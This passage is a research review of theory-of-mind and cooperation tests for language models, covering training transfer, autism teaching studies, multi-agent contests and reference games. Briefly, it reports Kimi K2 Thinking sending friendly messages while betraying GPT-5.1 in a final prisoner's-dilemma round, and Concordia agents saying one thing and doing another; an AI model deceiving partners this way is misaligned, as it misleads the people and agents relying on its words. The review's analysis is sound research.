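The model also generalised well to new settings. When GPT-5 rewrote OpenToM's household stories to take place in a hospital, a museum and an airport, the model's score fell by 7 points if it had been trained with supervised fine-tuning and by 1 point if it had been trained by reinforcement learning with reasoning.

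Another test resembles the altered stories that earlier models failed on. GPT-5 changed a few words in each story to flip the right answer, for example by making a character dislike something instead of liking it. On the changed OpenToM stories, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, and from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning with reasoning. These scores imply that the first model got both versions right in 49% to 66% of cases, and the second in 70% to 81%. The ranges do not overlap, so the second model was better at following the detail that mattered. The same holds for ToMATO.

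This result shows that Sarangi and Salam's finding does not hold for all reinforcement learning on social questions, or for all models of this size, since both studies used the same 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of training data clearly matters, but the evidence for transfer from one dataset to another is weaker. The gain on ToMATO, the only clean target, was 2.9 points. The gain on ExploreToM was 9 points, but Zhong and colleagues had themselves found that simple rules can answer most of its questions, so some of that improvement may be better tracking of rooms and containers.

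Zhong and colleagues trained on about 2,800 OpenToM questions, around three times as many as Sarangi and Salam took from any one dataset, and used a different training algorithm. Neither group trained a model on another clean dataset and then tested it on OpenToM, which would be the most direct check on the first result.

### Larger, more varied and harder training sets

Training on ExploreToM has not always made models worse elsewhere. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), who created it, got nearly the opposite result in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. Their program builds a story from actions such as entering a room, moving an object, telling somebody a secret or salting an apple, and records what each character knows. It searches for sequences of actions that a chosen model gets wrong, and a language model can then turn the bare outline into a more natural story. The answers come from the program's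 record, so they do not depend on a language model's judgement.

Sclar and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on HiToM, but only from 75% to 81% on BigToM. Its F1 score on OpenToM rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Its score on FANToM stayed close to zero, which they attribute to length, since FANToM conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens and the training stories had at most 300.

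Gains were larger on tests that more closely resemble the training data. ToMi and HiToM are built from much the same few actions as ExploreToM, while the other tests have richer stories. This resemblance may also explain why HiToM scores rose here but fell in the two later studies. Sclar and colleagues trained on the bare outlines as well as the finished stories, and the outlines look much more like HiToM's template. Sarangi and Salam used only the finished stories, and about a ninetieth as many questions. The base models also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

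One finding suggests that Sclar's model learned more than how to track objects. Sclar and colleagues trained five versions on different proportions of stories in which at least one question required tracking beliefs, and a high proportion was crucial for doing well on ToMi. Such stories are rare unless someone searches for them. When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random, at least 78% contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. Ordinary text may similarly contain few cases in which what someone believes differs from what is true, although fiction presumably contains more.

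Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) relied on the difficulty of their training questions instead of the quantity in *Social-R1*. Experts wrote 800 multiple-choice questions with traps such as changes that a character does not see. Human experts got nearly 90% right, while OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 scored below 61%. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 of the questions, then tested them on six test sets from other sources.

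The researchers compared a reward based mainly on the final answer with one that also covered the reasoning. For the second, GPT-4o checked that the reasoning moved in order from social cues to thoughts, goals and a response, a trained model scored whether each step fitted the story, and a formula penalised repetition and excessive length. The table shows the results for the larger model.

| Test | Untrained | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for reasoning too |
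|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (everyday situations) | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| SimpleToM (using beliefs to predict behaviour) | 61.8% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| HiToM (nested beliefs) | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

This transfer is broader than in any of the other studies, and it took only 700 questions. The model had not trained on HiToM, so it could not have learned the quirks of that test's template from the training data. But the gains are somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The untrained model scored 79.3% on MotiveBench and 64.8% on EmoBench with its reasoning mode switched off, so part of the improvement on those tests may come from fixing a reasoning mode that was working badly. Much of the remaining gain comes from SimpleToM. Without SimpleToM,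 and compared with the untrained model's better mode on each test, the average gain is 4.6 points from rewarding answers alone and 6.6 from rewarding reasoning too.

The jump on SimpleToM may also reflect a change in how the model used a skill it already had. GPT-5's score on that test rose from 74% to 99% in a condition that added the character's mental state, so it evidently had trouble connecting beliefs to behaviour. Claude 1.3 had a similar problem in BigToM, and one demonstration largely fixed it.

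The kind of reward made more difference for the smaller model. Calculated the same way, its average gain was 0.7 points from rewarding answers alone and 5.7 from rewarding reasoning as well. Wu and colleagues take this sort of result as evidence that their method teaches genuine social reasoning. On HiToM, at least, the full reward may instead have helped largely by preventing overly long reasoning. When they removed the reward for keeping to a suitable length, the larger model's reasoning became about three and a half times as long and its score fell from 70.8% to 62.7%. This fits Gong's finding that long reasoning often lowers scores on that test.

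All the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model might learn the general rule where a smaller one learns a shortcut, or it might just learn better shortcuts. On ExploreToM, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models reached almost the same score after training, as one would expect if answering the questions doesn't require much capacity.

### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

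When a trained model fails to transfer, fine-tuning itself may be the cause. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either by fine-tuning the model on it or by putting it in the prompt. They used invented facts that were not about social situations. One set compared imaginary things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They tested whether the model could tell that glon are less dangerous than femp.

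In another set, the model learned from sentences such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time", and then had to name the person from the description. With the whole set in the prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, because it always preferred names that had correctly completed training sentences. It had learned which answers tend to be right, as a model trained on HiToM may have done.

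The prompt's advantage was smaller in the other experiments, though still large for syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." and noticeable for the imaginary comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues also built a set of linked facts about 110 invented categories, based on real animals and objects. Here fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the set supported them. When the model was given only the larger group a category belonged to and had to infer everything else, the prompt hardly helped either.

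They largely closed the gap by having a model read the training data in its prompt and write down what followed from it, then adding these inferences to the training set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often did better than giving the model the data in its prompt. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning also trains the model on inferences it wrote itself, which may be part of why it transferred better than fine-tuning on bare answers.

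The experiments covered only one model, and learning a fact is different from learning how to answer a kind of question. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that Sarangi and Salam's result shows what the model could do with the same stories in its prompt. Researchers could run a matched experiment on false beliefs by putting a few hundred solved HiToM stories in the prompt of one copy of the model, training another copy on the same stories, and testing both on OpenToM.

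### Teaching children to pass false-belief tasks

In the 1990s, John Swettenham used a computer to teach autistic children the Sally-Anne task, which most autistic children had failed in the 1985 study that introduced it. His program told the children whether each answer was right and, if it was wrong, explained that Sally thinks the ball is where she left it. *Thought-bubbles help children with autism* (Wellman, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 2002) reports that most of the children eventually learned to solve the task and could then do it with dolls, but they consistently failed other tests of theory of mind. Swettenham suspected that they had learned a rule such as "look in the container where the ball is not hidden". Children who used that rule would fail a true-belief control.

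Hadwin, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1996), in *Can we teach children with autism to understand emotions, belief, or pretence?*, compared teaching autistic children about emotions, beliefs and pretend play. The children learned to pass tasks about emotions and beliefs, and two months later they still passed with unfamiliar materials if the tasks had a similar structure. They did no better in areas they had not been taught, and the teaching did not significantly increase spontaneous pretend play. Hadwin and colleagues thought the children might be using rules without understanding the concepts. These results look much like Sarangi and Salam's table, with lasting gains on the practised kind of question and none elsewhere. However, understanding emotions and understanding beliefs may be partly separate skills, so a child could really learn one without improving at the other.

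In two studies from the late 1990s, other researchers tried to teach children what a thought is by having them slot photographs into a doll's or mannequin's head to represent what it was thinking. In one, seven of eight children learned to say where Sally would look, but none could consistently say what she thought. In the other, eight children taught this way got 22% of the answers right across five new tasks, compared with 4% for eight who were not.

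Wellman and colleagues used cartoon thought-bubbles instead. When a cardboard Sally looked at a ball, she was given a bubble with a ball in it, and she kept the bubble when she left the room. If Anne then moved the ball, the bubble stayed the same. The children also practised with objects that nobody moved, so they could not pass the lessons by always choosing the other container. In the first study, six of seven children then passed a similar task with teddy bears. Only two passed a task about a sweet tube containing a paper clip, and both had passed it before the teaching.

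The second study had ten children and more careful lessons. The table shows their scores before and after.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, as in the lessons | 30% | 80% |
| Teddy bears, with a moved marble | 25% | 80% |
| Unexpected contents of a tube or box | 40% | 80% |
| Which of two dolls knows what is in a box | 20% | 60% |

Wellman and colleagues concluded that the children were probably reasoning about thoughts. The best sign of this is the improvement on the tube or box, because the lessons had covered only objects that move. With so few children, though, that improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. The result on the last task is less convincing because the task has two possible answers, so 60% is about what guessing would produce. The study also had no untaught group for comparison, and the children took the same tests twice.

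*Using systemising to facilitate social competence in autism* (Owens, 2008) reported a less promising result. Twenty young autistic children watched *The Transporters*, a cartoon about vehicles with human faces, for 15 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They became better than a comparison group at recognising emotions in the cartoon, but not in real faces.

In *Interventions based on the Theory of Mind cognitive model*, Fletcher-Watson, McConnell and colleagues (2014) reviewed this kind of teaching for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They rated the evidence as low or very low quality and could not be confident that the apparent benefits would hold up in better studies. They called for larger samples and studies that follow children over time. In a commentary on the review, Paynter, Keen and Rose (2016) also described the practical support for such teaching as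 limited.

Researchers also dispute what the children lacked. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019) points out that children with several other conditions, including specific language impairment and cerebral palsy, also fail false-belief tasks. If some children fail because of the task's other demands, a lesson with thought-bubbles could raise their scores just by making the question easier to follow.

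## Cooperating and communicating with unfamiliar partners

In most of the tests so far, nothing a model said about Noor could affect her. If the model also worked in the café, it would have to decide whether to mention the almond milk, find words she understood, notice if she had misunderstood and try again. Noor would also form her own expectations of the model and act on them. A model could predict characters in stories accurately and still be bad at working with her. A model with worse predictions might manage, because a real partner can correct a mistake as soon as it matters.

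In these tests, "zero-shot" usually means that the partner is new, as in the Hanabi studies, and sometimes that the setting is new too. The model can still learn about its partner during the interaction if the prompt includes what the partner has said and done. How well a model does on first contact is therefore a separate question from how much it improves afterwards.

### Familiar games with unfamiliar players

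*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a way to test how agents handle new partners separately from how they handle new settings. Melting Pot is a collection of simulated games, mostly for about eight players, for testing reinforcement learning agents. Each test combines a substrate (the map, objects and rules) with a background population of other players. Developers may train their agents on the substrate, but the test uses background players the agents have not met before, and the agents cannot train further once it starts.

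*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) scores a test by the average reward of the agents under evaluation, excluding the strangers' rewards, and describes two ways of mixing the two groups. In resident mode, the agents under evaluation outnumber the strangers, which usually tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few strangers present. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and an agent under evaluation may have to notice and adopt their conventions.

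In the example of the household where everyone knocks on the table before sitting down, a resident test would put one stranger who never knocks among several copies of the agent, while a visitor test would put one copy among strangers who all knock. The visitor test is better evidence that the agent can work out what strangers expect, because in a resident test most of the agent's partners are copies of itself, and they may cooperate well just because they are alike.

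### The Concordia Contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, adapted this design to language models for a 2024 contest. All 25 teams had to use the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it. This code controlled what the model remembered and what it had to consider before acting. The agents then played out social situations in text, and a program called the Game Master determined the results of their actions.

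There were five types of setting. Friends had to agree on a pub although some pubs might be closed, fruit merchants haggled over prices, and workers decided whether to strike. The elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Teams could practise on public versions of these settings. The final evaluation used 14 unseen scenarios, which changed the time, place, number of players and other players' strategies.

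Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was each scenario's theoretical minimum and 1 its maximum. The overall mean was 0.426, though the average in one scenario approached 0.9. The overall mean is hard to interpret by itself, because no people took part and even an ideal player might not reach the maximum with a stubborn partner. Comparison with the organisers' simple "rational agent" is more informative. Only five agents clearly beat it, and most of the others did about as well or significantly worse.

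Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the rational baseline in persuasion, and the weakest agents were particularly bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

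With only five types of setting, these labels are difficult to tell apart from the settings. Only the reality show had the label for following conventions, and only the pub game had the one for coordination. If agents did badly on the reality show for another reason, such as miscalculating payoffs, their low scores would look like trouble with conventions.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues caution that the low final scores may reflect overfitting to the practice scenarios rather than a fundamental limit on how well language models cooperate. The teams would have caused this overfitting by adjusting their code to suit those scenarios, much as a model learns shortcuts from its training data. But the final evaluation also included some deliberately uncooperative partners, which might have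 lowered the scores even of agents that had not overfitted.

Rankings also depended on who else was playing. The agent MegaMind, which chose between several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, came first in the main evaluation on Elo, a rating based on comparisons between pairs of players. The organisers then had the top five agents and the rational baseline play one another. In this final, MegaMind came last on Elo, although three other ranking methods placed it fourth. The winner had come fourth in the main evaluation. Its code had the model look for common ground between the other players while taking its own expected profit into account.

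Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and its output was sometimes irrelevant to the game. Participants also complained that their agents said one thing and did another. The contest is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to build a cooperative agent around a weak model than of what the strongest models can do.

### Stronger models in mixed-motive games

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested eleven newer models on 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict. The easiest are one-off dilemmas for two players. Others involve repeated encounters or groups, and the hardest involve hidden information, as in poker or Werewolf, where some players secretly work against the rest. The models had no demonstrations, and 50 people played the same games for comparison. Each player received scores out of 100 for its actions, stated reasons and messages. The table gives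 a selection of these scores.

| Player | Actions, one-off games | Actions, repeated games | Actions, hidden information | Reasons, hidden information | Messages, hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 92.7 | 89.0 | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| People | 86.3 | 82.2 | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

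These three models all scored higher than people for their actions, but the action score measures more than how much a player won. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, three of the score's four equal parts reward cooperating, refraining from exploiting a cooperative partner, and reaching mutual cooperation. A person who betrays a stranger they will never meet again loses marks for a choice that many economists would call rational. The models therefore scored higher partly because they behaved more as the designers wanted.

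The drop in the models' scores from one-off to repeated games doesn't show that they adapted poorly to their partners, because people's scores fell by about as much and the repeated games were mostly different games with different scoring. A run of cooperation can also make a model look like a more reliable partner than it is. In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and betrayed it in the last, when GPT-5.1 could no longer retaliate. Kimi's stated reasons had become steadily more selfish while its messages stayed friendly.

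Xie and colleagues found that reasoning models such as GPT-5 pro explained their decisions well in private but communicated poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the explanations and messages, including its own, and its messages had the highest average score at all four difficulty levels. Xie and colleagues report no significant favouritism towards any company's models, and a second judge found the same broad pattern. The gap for GPT-5 pro is also too large for a slight bias to explain.

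Xie and colleagues' claim that people were more consistent than the models across the three scores is weaker. In the three hidden-information games they describe in detail, people's scores were closer together than GPT-5.1's, but no closer than Claude's. The paper lists actions and messages among the data collected from people, but not written reasons, so it is unclear what people's scores for reasons are based on. It also does not report how the models did with human partners.

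### People and GPT-5 describing ambiguous figures

A simpler kind of game shows more clearly how partners adapt to each other. One player describes a picture, and the other has to pick it out from a set. The pictures are often tangrams, figures made from triangles and other simple shapes, which have no agreed names. When two people play repeatedly, they may soon shorten "dancer with raised arm" to "dancer". Such a shared way of referring to a figure, developed through play, is called a convention.

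*From partners to populations* (2021) explains this shortening as a trade-off between informing the listener and saving effort. In a simplified version, the speaker chooses the description with the highest value of

U = ln p − cn

where p is the speaker's estimate of the probability that the listener will pick the right figure, n is the number of words and c is the cost of each word. Suppose that c is 0.1, and that at first the speaker gives "dancer" a 50% chance of success and "dancer with raised arm" an 80% chance. Their values are −0.79 and −0.62, so the speaker uses the longer description. After a few successes, the estimates rise to 90% and 95%. The values are now −0.21 and −0.45, and "dancer" wins. If words cost nothing, the longer description would stay ahead, because 95% is still better than 90%.

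*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models and mixed pairs. The partners took turns describing ten tangrams, each appearing once in every block of ten turns, and both saw the right answer after each turn. The 109 people in the first experiment did not know whether their partner was human.

| Pair | Accuracy in first block | Accuracy in fifth block |
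|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

People's descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6, while those in the GPT-5 pairs went only from 58 to 56. Being identical was not enough for the copies of GPT-5 to understand each other especially well at first. They improved by repeating themselves, and by the end their wording overlapped between blocks about twice as much as people's did. In terms of the formula, they behaved like speakers who face no penalty for using more words.

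Mixed pairs struggled partly because people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% in GPT-5 pairs, where most descriptions included geometry. People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a copy of itself, it reused more of the previous wording if that wording had worked, but it showed no reliable sign of doing so with human listeners.

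In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. This "humanlike" prompt shortened messages in mixed pairs to the human level and produced a similar mixture of analogies and geometry. GPT-5 began to reuse wording that had worked, accuracy rose somewhat, and 59% of people took it for human, compared with 12% under the original prompt. But mixed pairs were still much less accurate than human pairs, and their wording overlapped less. When two copies of GPT-5 were paired with each other under the same prompt, they were brief and highly accurate.

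Jones and colleagues conclude that forming conventions depends on the pair, and that partners need compatible ways of interpreting what they see. That is plausible, but the prompt could also be part of the problem. They had refined the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5, so it may have suited listeners that find GPT-5's abbreviations easy to follow. It also told GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions as the game progressed, whereas a considerate speaker would wait for signs that the listener had understood. It would help to know how accuracy differed between turns when the person described the figure and turns when GPT-5 did.

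### Opposite results from a similar game

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, got almost the reverse result with pictures of baskets. One partner described twelve baskets in order, and the other picked them out of a larger set and put them in the same order. Each pair did this four times, keeping the same roles and chatting freely. Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for human pairs but fell from 92% to 77% for pairs of GPT-5.2 models.

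In the first round, the models did better than people with baskets and worse with tangrams, but by the last round both rankings had reversed. A researcher who tested only the first round would have reached the wrong conclusion about later rounds in both games.

When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by an average of 15 points a round. When the person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other group and did not improve, even though these pairs talked far more than human pairs did. Some people stopped asking GPT-5.2 for clarification when its answers did not help.

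Zeng and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of building common ground, the shared knowledge that lets partners say less. But some of the decline happened because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, so a listener could understand a description and still put the basket in the wrong place. GPT-5.2 also ran with its reasoning switched off to keep the conversation moving. In a few extra games between copies of the model with reasoning switched on, final accuracy was between 92% and 100%. Zeng and colleagues did not count this as evidence of common ground because accuracy had not risen steadily, but it had started at 92% or higher and had little room to rise.

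Jones then joined several members of Zeng's team to find out why their studies disagreed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 played five rounds with the baskets. One prompt asked them to be informative but concise. The other, based on Jones's, explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions from round to round.

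The GPT-5.5 pairs used about 710 words a round under the first prompt and about 173 under the second, more explicit one. GPT-5.2 dropped from about 1,250 words to 465. With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 settled on labels such as "bunny red eye" and still got 97.5% right. The models could evidently follow an instruction to be brief, but they did not infer from a general principle that a familiar basket needs fewer words. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including the format of the answers, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole difference.

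Zeng and colleagues attribute the earlier disagreement to prompting. This explains the length of the descriptions well, but not the fall in accuracy, since accuracy was high under both prompts in the follow-up. The fall is more likely to be due to memory. In the first basket study, GPT-5.2 saw only the current round's pictures, as a person would, but it couldn't remember what "the scary rodent" looked like, as a person could. In the follow-up, the prompt also contained the pictures and feedback from earlier rounds, as it had in the tangram experiments. The follow-up also corrected some of the code, so memory may not be the only reason.

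Two copies of one model also communicate unusually easily with each other. When the first basket study paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, first-round accuracy was 25% or 33%, depending on which model gave the descriptions, compared with 92% for two copies of GPT-5.2. The figures for the mixed pairs are very rough, because there were at most two games in each arrangement. In a separate puzzle task that Zeng and colleagues cite, people adopted GPT-4.1's expressions more readily than it adopted theirs.

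### Teaching a model to be brief

Training can give a model an incentive to be brief, which it otherwise lacks. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 write four descriptions of a picture, and another model guessed which picture each one described. They then trained Gemma to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that were longer or had failed. The simulated games covered several rounds, but during training the researchers never compared a description with earlier ones or told Gemma to reuse its words.

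Gemma then played with people it had not trained with, using new sets of four pictures. Over the course of a game, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while people's success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to versions of it without this training.

Both parts of the reward were necessary. A version trained only for success was more accurate with people, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. When a version was trained only for brevity, a simulated listener guessed at close to chance. The first version corresponds to dropping the penalty for words from the formula, and the second to dropping the listener's chance of success.

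So a model and a person can settle on a convention, even though Jones's mixed pairs failed to. However, Vaduguru and colleagues gave their model an easier task. It worked with four pictures instead of ten, and it always did the describing, so it never had to understand a person's description or adopt a name the person had proposed. They had also adapted its vision to tangrams using human-written descriptions, so it may have started with something like a human way of seeing the figures, which Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 lacked.

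Vaduguru and colleagues' work also shows how a listener can succeed without interpreting the pictures. If every picture keeps the same label throughout a game, the listener can look up which label went with a description last time and give that label again. They prevented this when training their listener by showing it the pictures again in a new order before each guess. In other experiments, two copies of a model that repeat long descriptions almost word for word could be relying on similar matching. This would be enough to raise accuracy from round to round, but it would help little with a person who describes the same figure slightly differently each time.

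A more demanding test would replace the listener halfway through the game. A speaker that keeps track of what each partner knows should go back to "dancer with raised arm" for the new listener. One that shortens its descriptions because it is a later round would keep saying "dancer".
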